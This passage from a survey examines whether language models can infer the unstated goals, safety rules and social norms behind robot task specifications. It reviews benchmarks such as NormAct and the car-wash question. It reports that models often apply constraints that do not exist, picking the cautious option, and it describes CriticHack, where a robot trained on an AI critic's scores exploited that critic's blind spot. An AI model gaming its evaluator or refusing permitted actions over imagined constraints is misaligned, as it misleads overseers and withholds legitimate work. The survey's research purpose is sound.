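The expected plan was the shortest plan that an ordinary planner found for the human's copy. The researchers kept a pair of copies only if the false beliefs made this plan shorter and the plan would fail in the robot's real situation. In the tea example, the human might falsely believe that the kettle has already boiled. The language models received the expected plan, the domain, and both copies of the problem, with only the robot's remaining goals filled in. They had to name all the human's goals.

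Two of the four models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, completed most of the problems. Mistral ran out of time or context on most problems outside the blocks domain, and Llama finished only 34 of the 500. Averaged over the five domains, Gemma recovered 39% of the hidden goals and Qwen 58%. Gemma got 18% of the problems fully right, naming every goal and nothing extra, and Qwen got 29%. Results varied widely by domain. Qwen got 52% of the rover problems fully right but only 12% of the satellite problems.

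Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this drop. If a model recovers each hidden item with probability r, and its misses are independent, it recovers all k of them with probability

$$r^k$$

The problems had about two hidden goals each on average. If misses were independent, the chance of finding every hidden goal with r = 0.58 and k = 2 would be 34%, which is also the share of problems in which Qwen named exactly the hidden goals. With five hidden goals, the chance would be 7%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, but a proposer that finds somewhat more than half of the unstated constraints will rarely complete a specification that has many of them.

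The models also added goals that the human did not have. On average, 17% of Gemma's answers and 11% of Qwen's contained at least one. In the blocks domain, 82% of Mistral's answers did, with about four such goals in each.

Because the researchers deleted goals at random, this experiment measures inference from a plan more than common sense. There is no everyday reason to want block 3 on block 4, so a model without the plan could only guess. People writing specifications instead leave out what seems too obvious to mention, such as knocking on a bedroom door, and common sense can help a model find these omissions. However, an expected plan may leave out the same obvious things as the goal. Someone describing how a carer brings tea might well write "she takes it to room 12" and never mention the knock.

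A complete plan can still leave the person's goals and reasons unclear. Sikes and Sreedharan point out that the human's true goals are some subset of the state in which the expected plan ends, and the model has to infer which subset. If the last step lifts block 2 off block 1, the person may want the robot to hold block 2 or may only want block 1 to be clear. If the person who wrote the tea order expects the robot to take the back corridor, the reason could be the child, a wet floor, or a mistaken idea of the building.

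The models could have asked the human about possible omissions. None did so unprompted, although the prompt told them to give a final answer, which left little room for questions. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan instructed the models to ask questions first. Gemma asked two on average, Qwen four and Mistral six. Most of the questions were about how the plan related to the goals. For example, one model asked whether the human wanted a picture of a particular target, because the plan included calibrating for it. The stated goal alone would probably not have prompted that question.

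A version of DeepSeek-R1 that was given the list of true goals answered the questions in place of the human. The table compares the two experiments where they used the same wording, again with averages over the five domains.

| | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals recovered | 39% | 54% | 58% | 55% |
| Problems fully right | 18% | 24% | 29% | 24% |
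| Answers with invented goals | 17% | 33% | 11% | 36% |

Asking questions helped Gemma, mostly in the blocks domain, where the share of problems it got fully right rose from 13% to 42%. It did not help Qwen, and both models invented goals much more often afterwards. The simulated human partly explains these results. DeepSeek, which played that role, sometimes made false statements, such as that the listed goals were exhaustive. At other times it recited the true goals, so the model only had to copy them. A real author can't recite goals that never came to mind, but could immediately answer "should the robot knock first?" The experiment therefore gives little indication of how much asking a real author would help.

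### The plan the robot would carry out

Few authors will write out a full expected plan, whereas the planner produces the robot's own plan anyway. In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) use one language model to act and a second to criticise what the first one did:

1. The *actor*, GPT-4.1, chooses the robot's next high-level action.
2. As in the Safety Chip, a program blocks any action that breaks an LTL rule, and the actor has to choose again.
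3. After the run, the *critic*, o3-mini, receives the whole trajectory as a list of true propositions and actions, and writes new rules for later runs.

The critic is thus a proposer that works from a trace. Its rules all have the form `G(s → X a)`, where `X` means "in the next state", `s` describes a situation, and `a` requires or forbids an action. One of the rules for Minecraft is `G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)`, which means that an agent that has a wooden pickaxe should not make another. Most rules come from error messages, such as the one produced when the robot tries to soak a rag that is not in a sink, and from actions that the critic judges wasteful. The situation `s` must have occurred in the trace, so a trace in which no child appears can't lead to a rule about children.

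Gokhale and colleagues tested this in two environments. On 100 simulated household chores, the actor completed 47% alone and 72% with the critic. The critic ran only on chores that had failed, for up to two rounds, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, the agent had to mine a diamond from scratch, which requires making a series of tools. The actor alone succeeded in four of five runs, averaging 45.5 actions, and with the critic it succeeded in all five, averaging 35.8. The share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

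These results show that a model can read a trace, find a fault in it and write a formula that a program then enforces, but not that it would raise safety or etiquette constraints. The "unsafe" actions in the Minecraft results are illegal moves, such as mining iron without a suitable pickaxe. For the household chores, the critic is told to find the action that the robot repeated most and block it where it is unnecessary. Gokhale and colleagues leave safety constraints to human experts. Their critic looks for ways to reach the goal in fewer steps, so it might well treat a knock as a wasted step.

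LogicGuard also discards rules in a way that suits efficiency better than safety. If one rule blocks the actor more than a fixed number of times, the system removes it so that the agent can try something else. If the rules together block every action, the system falls back on a minimal handwritten set, and the critic later rewrites the rules that conflicted. If a child played in the corridor for half an hour, the child rule could block the robot so many times that the system removed the rule while the child was still there.

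### Critics that watch a video

A symbolic trace contains only what the domain represents. It might show that the robot opened a cupboard, but not that it nearly tore off the door. Several researchers have therefore given models videos of robots at work.

A robot can reach its goal and still perform the task badly. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), human annotators rated robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. One of these models, π0, successfully picked up an object 161 times, but the annotators rated only 25 of these runs as high quality. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that household benchmarks that score only the final state of the objects reveal little about safety.

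In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote temporal logic clauses for eight kinds of fault, such as pressing too hard on furniture, moving a neighbouring object or tilting something in transit, and had a program check recorded runs against them. Fifteen controllers succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet broke at least one clause in 18% to 28% of runs. In a simulated kitchen, between 38% and 56% of the *successful* runs broke one. But people had to think of all eight kinds of fault. The simulated scenes contain no humans, and the clauses don't cover closeness to people, burns or actual spills, so none of them would flag a robot carrying hot tea past a child.

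A model that comments freely on a video might find faults that nobody listed. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 175 videos of 51 household tasks, most of them filmed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. Each of the 114 test cases included a video in which the task succeeds but something is wrong, such as handing someone scissors point first, and a video of the same task done well. GPT-4V received up to 30 frames of a video and listed any undesirable behaviour.

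The model found 69% of the faults the researchers had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. It did much worse on the good videos, criticising 94% of them, almost always for events that had not happened. Of its 262 criticisms of the bad videos, 116 also contained such errors. When people told the model which of the events it mentioned had not occurred, the share of valid criticisms rose to 98%, but the share of faults it found fell to 63% because it tended to delete a faulty criticism instead of correcting it.

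Guan and colleagues also replaced the videos with written descriptions, and GPT-4 located and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases. They conclude that the model can mostly identify what people find undesirable but has trouble detecting whether it happened. That seems right, but whoever writes "the robot holds the scissors by the handle, with the blades towards the person" has already noticed what matters, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions did much of the filtering. In the tea task, someone who had not thought about knocking would just write that the robot entered the room.

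Much of the later work addresses only whether a task succeeded or how far it has got. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts by robots. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but were close to chance when it depended on contact between two parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success, whereas GPT-4V tended to criticise everything. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (2026) reports the same leniency in models that judged videos of people exercising.

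Training on examples of failure helps. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed models two images from a robot's attempts at a task and asked which was closer to completion. Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. A much smaller model they trained on successful and failed attempts by the same robot chose correctly 93.6% of the time. But the training labels recorded only whether the robot completed the task, so an attempt in which it delivered the tea without knocking would be labeled a success.

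A critic's errors matter more when a robot is trained on its scores. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle of several drawers, using a model's scores of the camera images as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When they trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether the right drawer was open, only success rose. The scoring model was good at telling successes from failures overall, because most failures visibly made little progress. But it could hardly tell the right drawer from the wrong one, and the training exploited this weakness.

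### The loop on the tea order

A planner and a critic can work in a loop. The planner returns a plan, the critic objects to something in it, a model or a person turns the objection into a clause, and the planner plans again. In the tea example, suppose there are now three routes to room 12. From shortest to longest, they are the main corridor, the route through room 9, and a new one through the dining room. The specification starts as `F delivered`, and the planner looks for the shortest plan that satisfies it.

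| Round | Plan | Objection | Clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leave the fridge open, take the main corridor, enter room 12 | the hot cup passes a child | `G(holding_hot → ¬near_child)` |
| 2 | leave the fridge open, cut through room 9, enter room 12 | a resident is asleep in room 9 | `G(asleep_9 → ¬in_room_9)` |
| 3 | leave the fridge open, go through the dining room, enter room 12 | the fridge is still open | `G(fridge_open → F ¬fridge_open)` |
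| 4 | close the fridge, go through the dining room, enter room 12 | none | none |

The second round shows how the loop can find constraints that a single request could miss. The first plan never went near room 9, so the critic had no reason to flag it. A proposer given only the goal and a map would have had to predict the detour that the child rule causes.

Turning an objection into a clause takes judgement, because many clauses would rule out the same plan. In round 1, `G ¬in_main_corridor` would also have ruled out the plan, but it would needlessly forbid the corridor at night, when it is empty, and would not protect a child in the dining room. In Guan and colleagues' tests, only 69% of GPT-4V's valid criticisms identified the cause as well as the fault. They also built a loop with a real robot, which in one task had to take a spoon out of a jar of pasta sauce. The critic's objection was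 that sauce had dripped onto the counter. In response, the model that wrote the robot's program changed the spoon's path, although the robot should have waited for the sauce to drip back into the jar.

If each new clause rules out the plan that prompted it, the loop can't return the same plan twice, because adding clauses can only remove traces. If the number of possible traces is finite, for example because plans have a maximum length, the loop must end, either with a plan that the critic accepts or with no plan. Each plan is also at least as long as the one before, because the planner chooses the shortest plan from a smaller set.

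The number of rounds depends heavily on the critic. A critic that flags 94% of good behaviour would keep adding clauses until it happened to report no problem or no plan was left. A lenient critic would end the loop early. Gokhale and colleagues stopped after two rounds. In Minecraft, they did so because performance had stabilised. Guan and colleagues' loop stops when the critic reports no undesirable behaviour, as in the table.

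The loop above stops after four rounds without adding the knocking rule. Its last round shows only that the critic raised no objection to $\pi_4$. The specification is complete only if the author would accept every trace in $\mathrm{Tr}(\varphi_4)$, and this may be false for two reasons.

The critic may have missed a fault in the plans it examined. In every plan in the table, the robot enters room 12 without knocking, so the critic had four chances to object. If it missed this fault at random 31% of the time, which is GPT-4V's miss rate in Guan and colleagues' tests, it would miss it all four times in about 1% of cases. The loop therefore works well against random misses, but more rounds make no difference if the critic never treats an unannounced robot as a problem.

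The critic also never examined the other plans that the final specification allows. Suppose that at lunchtime the dining room fills with adults. The robot must now carry a hot cup between crowded tables, and the rule about children does not apply. The planner may well return the same sequence of actions that the critic accepted when the room was empty. Running the loop again for each new situation would help if it happened before the robot moved. LogicGuard's critic learns from completed runs, which is harmless in Minecraft, but in a care home the robot could hurt a child before the critic learns from the run. Guan and colleagues recommend a faithful simulator where one is available.

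Showing the critic several different plans in each round, or the same order in several simulated scenes, would cover more of $\mathrm{Tr}(\varphi)$ but would take more queries. Comparing the planner's plan with the expected plan could also help. If the author's plan for the tea delivery includes a knock and the planner's doesn't, an ordinary program can list the difference, and the author only has to say whether it matters.

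## Etiquette and social norms as constraints

The knocking rule is harder to suggest and to write down than the child rule. Hot tea can scald a child in any building, but whether a robot should knock depends on whether room 12 is a bedroom or a lounge, who is inside, and what people there expect of a visitor. The rule also has exceptions. For example, a carer who hears a fall should go in without waiting for an answer. Breaking the rule usually embarrasses someone but seldom causes an emergency.

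Etiquette can also depend on who owns an object. *How to Raise a Robot* (Hemken, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that has to clear the table in a care-home resident's room without moving anything personal. The table holds dirty dishes that belong to the home, a newspaper that the resident paid for, and a diary. In the PDDL version, the action that clears an object has the precondition `non_personal`, and the researchers labelled each object by hand. They doubted that this would scale, because somebody would have to consider every action, object and policy. They also described the table to ChatGPT in English, told it to act as a planner, and asked it to leave alone whatever it would consider personal. GPT-4 always cleared the dishes and left the newspaper and the diary. GPT-3.5 sometimes cleared the newspaper.

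The researchers had labelled the newspaper `non_personal`, so GPT-4 disagreed with them, and I see nothing in the scene that shows which was right. Only the resident knows whether yesterday's paper is rubbish. This was a toy example with models that are now long out of date, but a better model would have the same problem with the newspaper.

People who share a culture also disagree about etiquette. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as an Indian dinner where guests wait for the host but one would rather eat while the food is hot. In a study across five countries, participants agreed with each other least about scenarios from their own culture.

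### A hard knocking rule and a soft one

As a hard constraint, `¬enter W knocked` removes every trace in which the robot enters without knocking first. If the robot has one gripper and needs it free to knock, the only plans left are those in which it first puts the cup down, perhaps on a low table in the corridor. The child rule permits this because it covers only hot drinks that the robot is *holding*. The planner could satisfy both rules by leaving a scalding drink within a toddler's reach.

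An author can write exceptions into a hard rule. For example, `(enter → emergency) W knocked` lets the robot enter without knocking in an emergency. But the domain then needs a proposition for emergencies and some way to decide when it is true. An author who forgot the rule will probably also forget some of its exceptions, such as a resident's request that the robot not knock during her nap.

The soft version in PDDL3 puts a price on entering without a knock:

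```
(:constraints
   (preference knock-first
      (sometime-before (entered room12) (knocked room12))))
(:metric minimize
   (+ (total-cost) (* 5 (is-violated knock-first))))
```

If knocking and waiting for an answer adds a cost of d to the plan, and the penalty is w, a planner that minimises the total will knock when

$$d < w$$

With a penalty of 5 for entering without knocking, the robot knocks if the penalty for waiting is 2 and walks straight in if it is 8. It therefore walks in on the residents who take longest to answer, perhaps because they are getting dressed.

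How the author groups the rooms also matters. Suppose the robot brings tea to twenty rooms and each knock costs 2. If a single preference covers all twenty rooms, PDDL3 applies the penalty of 5 once, however many rooms the robot enters unannounced. Knocking everywhere then costs 40 and knocking nowhere costs 5, so the robot never knocks. If each room has its own preference, the robot always knocks, because each skipped knock adds another 5.

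Hemken and colleagues suggest keeping symbolic "red lines" for the most important rules and using learned constraints for the rest, where a mistake does less damage. By that standard, the child rule should be hard and the knocking rule can be soft. I think the tea order can also be soft, provided the penalty for breaking it is well above anything the robot could save by hurrying.

One could also ask a language model which of its suggestions should be hard constraints, but the answer would depend on the model. Borah and colleagues had models choose between the cultural norm and the personal preference in each scenario. Mistral almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini chose the preference much more often. The models also relaxed norms more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in most Asian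 and Middle Eastern ones, which may reflect stereotypes in their training data.

### NormAct: polite and rude ways to reach a goal

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether models that plan a robot's actions follow norms that nobody mentions. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven types of task:

| Kind of norm | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Public rules | crossing a road, waiting in a queue |
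| Etiquette and interaction | not interrupting a conversation, giving way, walking up to someone before talking to them |
| Resource responsibility | turning off a tap, putting back a shared object, washing used dishes |
| Privacy and ownership | staying out of private rooms, respecting belongings |
| Social relationships | giving priority to an elderly person |

In every scene, the robot can reach its goal either politely or rudely. For example, the instruction might be "Please go to the trash bin across the road" when a crossing is visible but not mentioned. The model receives the robot's camera image, a second version of the image in which each object has a number, and a fixed list of actions such as `speak_to` and `open_door`. It has up to three rounds of planning and acting. One check tests whether the robot reached the goal, and another tests whether it followed the norm at every step,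 so a robot that walks in the road fails the second check even if it returns to the kerb. The researchers verified that each scene has at least one sequence of actions that passes both checks.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene three times, once with only the instruction, once with a reminder of the general category ("Please follow traffic rules"), and once with the specific rule ("Remember to use the crosswalk"). Without guidance, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, the robot reached the goal but broke the norm. The table shows how guidance changed these results and how a language model classified two of the main causes of failure.

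| Share of all trials | No guidance | Category reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Followed the norm and reached the goal | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Failed because the model overlooked the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Failed because it gave up the norm or the goal for the other | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

The assigned causes are approximate, since a person who checked 120 of them agreed with 81%. The checks on norms and goals are more reliable. Most are ordinary programs, and where a language model had to interpret what the robot said, a person agreed with the model's interpretation in 238 of 240 cases.

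Without guidance, the models never had the robot put the mop back after mopping the floor or wash the bowl after eating bread, though they reached the goal in over 60% of these trials. These chores come after the goal is met, and shutting the fridge door similarly contributes nothing to delivering the tea. Compliance with the rule to stay out of a friend's bedroom was 0.7% without guidance and rose to 71.3% once the model had the specific rule.

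Even with the rule in the prompt, more than a third of trials broke it, and prompting was also not enough in the Safety Chip experiments. Every scene has a solution that passes both checks, so a planner with the norm as a hard clause could find one if its domain had the right propositions. The 24.7% roughly indicates how often the clause would be missing if the person writing the specification relied on the model to act on norms unprompted.

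A robot can also follow a norm by not doing the task, such as by never asking for directions so that it never interrupts anyone. When the robot had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, the specific rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials that also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. A hard clause in a planner avoids this failure, since the planner must still reach the goal or report that it can't.

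NormAct measures something close to recall, since it tests each scene for one norm that the researchers chose in advance. It counts spurious norms only when they stop the robot from reaching its goal. The eleven norms are also not universal, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, some people would leave the bowl in the sink.

### Which information helps

The three conditions above do not separate a model that doesn't know a norm from one that fails to notice that it applies. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024), a paper on software agents that reason about norms, calls the two abilities involved norm discovery (finding out which norms a society has) and norm identification (working out which of them applies now).

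To see which kind of help matters more, Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the planner throughout and varied only the extra text it received. One version described the relevant parts of the scene without stating the norm, for instance that a marked crossing is visible between the robot and its destination. Another supplied norms from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 everyday norms. A search program picked the five norms that best matched the instruction, the visible objects and the location. The last version gave the planner a cue from a small model called NormPredictor.

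| Extra text for Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the relevant scene evidence | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| NormPredictor's cue | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description of the scene worked almost as well as the rule, so Gemini usually did not need to be given the norm. General norms from NormBank barely helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that picking out the relevant evidence is the greater difficulty, and that more general knowledge of norms would help less.

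I think the conclusion is broadly right, but the experiment overstates it in two ways. First, the descriptions were written by people who knew the norm, and choosing which facts to mention already requires most of the noticing. The description for the bedroom task even tells the model to consider whether it should go in although the door is open. Second, nobody checked whether the five norms from NormBank were relevant. If they weren't, we learn little from the result about how useful a relevant norm would have been. A search program also has to identify which norm applies, so it may have failed in the same way as the model.

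### NormPredictor as a proposer

NormPredictor is the part of this work closest to a proposer for a formal specification, because it produces an explicit norm that the planner did not have. It works in three steps:

1. It receives the robot's camera image and the goal, but not the norm.
2. It writes a short text that describes the relevant evidence and names a norm. One text of this kind, from its training data, describes two people talking on a waterfront path while a third stands alone by the railing, and concludes that the robot should wait or ask the third person for directions.
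3. The planner receives this text along with the goal and plans as usual.

The text is English, so a formal specification would need another step to translate it into something like `G(talking_A → ¬speak_to_A)`.

NormPredictor is a small vision-language model with about two billion parameters. To train it, Zhao and colleagues generated 1,100 images, 100 for each of the eleven tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote the target text from each image and its correct norm, and people screened the results. None of the images came from the benchmark.

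One of the researchers judged that NormPredictor named the correct norm in 67.3% of the 550 scenes. Its accuracy was highest for giving priority to an elderly person (100%) and lowest for queues (34%). For private rooms, 94% of its cues were correct, but Gemini's plans reached the goal and followed the norm in only 16% of those scenes.

In another version of the experiment, NormPredictor received the goal but not the image, while Gemini still received everything. Norm compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%, and the share of trials that met both checks fell from 46.0% to 15.8%. These drops show that the image matters, but compliance was still well above the 21.6% that Gemini reached alone, so some of the benefit came from associating a type of goal with a type of norm.

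That is a reason for caution about the 67.3%. The benchmark uses the same eleven norms that NormPredictor learned in training, so the figure measures how often it picked the right norm from a short, familiar list. It is unknown whether it would suggest a norm outside that list. For example, the robot in NormAct can knock on doors, but none of the tasks calls for it. The closest norm in the training data is the rule against entering a bedroom without permission.

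### When norms conflict

When two norms conflict, a model must weigh them as well as notice them. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) tests this with videos filmed by people wearing cameras. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. For each of 1,853 questions, a model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it, and also marks all the actions that would be sensible. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

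When Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions, they attributed over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the video. In NormAct, by contrast, the difficulty lay in connecting a norm to what was in view. EgoNormia's questions explicitly call for the most appropriate action, so the model doesn't have to work out that norms are relevant, but it still has to judge which behaviour is sensible and which norm matters more. Better models made a larger share of their errors in ranking norms, which suggests that ranking remains hard after the simpler mistakes disappear. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are probably out of date. The human score is also inflated, because the researchers filtered out many unclear questions and settled the validators' disagreements by hand.

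When a written description of the scene replaced the video, GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 21.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45.3% to 30.7%. Rezaei and colleagues argue that language is bad at capturing cues such as visible emotion and the distance between people. RoboGuard's text map would lose even more of this information.

A proposer that works from a list of ranked norms might also run into trouble when those norms are written in formal logic. If two hard clauses conflict, no plan can satisfy both, and if the clauses are soft, the planner only compares their penalties. In the hiking example, a person would satisfy both concerns by getting to dry ground first and then helping. A specification can include this order only if someone thinks to write it down.

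### Whose norms a model suggests

Language models seem to know the everyday norms of the United States well. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, mention an earlier study in which language models estimated American norms more accurately than most human participants did. To test whether this extends to other societies, they asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings in a survey where more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of 10 situations.

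The differences the models predicted between societies were less than half the size of the real ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies accept a given behaviour. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviours like talking or reading a newspaper, which matter more for a service robot. Using the local language helped only a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

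When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave default ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the U.S. estimates were second closest. These estimates differed from actual American opinion. Among the surveyed societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in how close its actual ratings were to the default ratings.

Other tests also suggest a tilt toward American culture, though not in every case. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), models had to choose the most appropriate reply for a given culture, and GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time for America and 48% for Korea. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found that the metaphors a model produces when no culture is named were closer to American ones for concepts such as time and death, but not consistently so for others.

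Naming the country in a prompt reduces language models' bias towards the norms of English-speaking countries. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, which a host in Indonesia should put aside to open later. Three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters generated free-form advice. When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points.

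The models also recognised norms more often than they followed them in their own advice. With the country named, they chose the right option out of two 76% to 87% of the time, but their advice matched the norm only 58% to 75% of the time. A model that suggests constraints has to generate them itself, so a multiple-choice test would overstate its ability.

An author who knows the local norm can state it in the prompt. When the prompt included both the country and the norm, the models' advice was right 93% to 96% of the time. But when the prompt stated the opposite of the real norm, the models often followed it, and the share of correct advice dropped to between 16% and 43%, lower than with no information at all. Arif and colleagues found that the models often still had the right knowledge, since blocking the false statement inside the model usually brought back the correct answer. If a proposer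 reads a care home's handbook, an outdated page would therefore probably override what the model knows about the residents' customs.

A model trained to propose norms may do better than a program that looks them up. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write down the norms relevant to a situation for a second model, which then answers the user. They took 610 norms from 124 countries and regions and wrote scenarios in which someone follows the norm, breaks it or has yet to act, so that the trained model would learn to recognise the norm in all three cases. On one test of cultural advice, the second model's answers mentioned at least one of the expected norms 52% of the time without help, 77% with the trained model's norms, and about 50% when a search program supplied norms from the training data instead.

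But most of that gain came from having a separate model list the norms first. The same model without the special training brought the figure to 73%. When people scored a sample of 50 scenarios, a version without that training but with three examples in its prompt did about as well as the trained one. This is encouraging for people writing specifications, since asking for the norms as a separate step gets most of the benefit without special training. Even with the trained model, only about half of the norms in the answers matched the expected ones.

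Cultural knowledge of this kind describes what most people in a country expect, but a specification usually concerns particular people. Borah and colleagues found that models can match the majority's choice in their scenarios but do not capture how much people disagree, with a correlation of at most 0.24 between the models' uncertainty and the participants'. A proposer given only the care home's country would suggest the majority's rule for room 12, even if the resident finds the knocking a nuisance and would say so if asked.

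## Which constraints models fail to raise

Should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. When this question spread on social media in February 2026, all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. When the company Opper AI put it to 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

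As with the tea order, nobody states the condition that matters because it seems too obvious to mention. The stated detail, the short distance, suggests the wrong answer.

A model may fail to suggest a constraint, such as that residents expect a knock, because it lacks the information or because the prompt didn't elicit it. Rewording the prompt may be enough in the second case, but in the first somebody has to supply the rule. Recall alone can't distinguish the two cases.

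### Distance against the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put the car-wash question to seven open-weight models, which let researchers read the exact probability of each possible answer. Five were Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each prompt the researchers computed

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

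so a positive score means that the model prefers walking. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across the three scenarios, these six models got 9 of 108 prompts right. GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a question about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model's answer depended on the car having to be there, *s* would be negative at every distance to the car wash. Instead, the car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve in every model, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount δ:

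$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The six failing models switched to recommending driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In effect, they treated the car's presence as a soft constraint that a short enough distance could outweigh. GPT-OSS-120B did the same, but it answered the original question correctly because it hardly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it recommend driving. Anyone who had asked only that question would have concluded that the model understood it.

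In another test, Li and colleagues replaced either the phrase about distance or the phrase about washing the car. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. Among the six failing models, the effect of distance was 9 to 38 times as large as the goal's when the new phrase implied the opposite, but only 1.2 to 19 times as large when the new phrase was vague. Because the ratio depended on the replacement text, the researchers treat this test as qualitative and base their conclusions on the curves.

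### Newer models and spurious constraints

Li and colleagues also tested hosted models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as they stood in July 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios for this test. An unstated constraint applies in one scenario of each pair, and a small edit removes it in the other. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. Human raters confirmed that the edit reversed the right answer. Each model chose between two actions seven times per scenario.

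This design measures both missed constraints, where a model ignores the constraint in the first version, and spurious ones, where it still acts on the constraint in the second.

| | Missed a constraint that applied | Applied one that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |
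| Human raters | 4% | 10% |

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios. Even so, the newer models rarely miss a constraint in this test and more often apply one that isn't there. On a test with only hidden-constraint scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored perfectly, but so would a model that always picks the cautious option.

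Models still do worst on constraints that require an object to be at the destination, as in the car-wash problem. The ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on these, compared with 92% to 100% on other kinds, and GPT-5.4 scored 47%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving, the correct answer, 46% of the time on average. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports a similar weakness in eight Claude and GPT models, which averaged 40% on questions of this type. That figure comes from only five questions, including whether to walk or sail to a dock where one's boat needs repairs.

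Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, did not fix the problem. Across all 100 of Tang's brainteasers, it raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three percentage points each.

A grader can introduce its own errors. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which constraint each scenario was about and had it grade the answers. In scenarios where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong. It made no mistakes when the rubric gave only the question and the right answer. This problem doesn't affect the figures in the table, because a simple program extracted each model's choice.

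### Knowing a constraint and raising it

Write U for the set of unstated constraints in a task, K for those the model would endorse if someone asked about each one directly, and R for those it raises by itself. Assuming that a model raises only what it would endorse,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R|}{|U|} = \frac{|K|}{|U|} \times \frac{|R|}{|K|}$$

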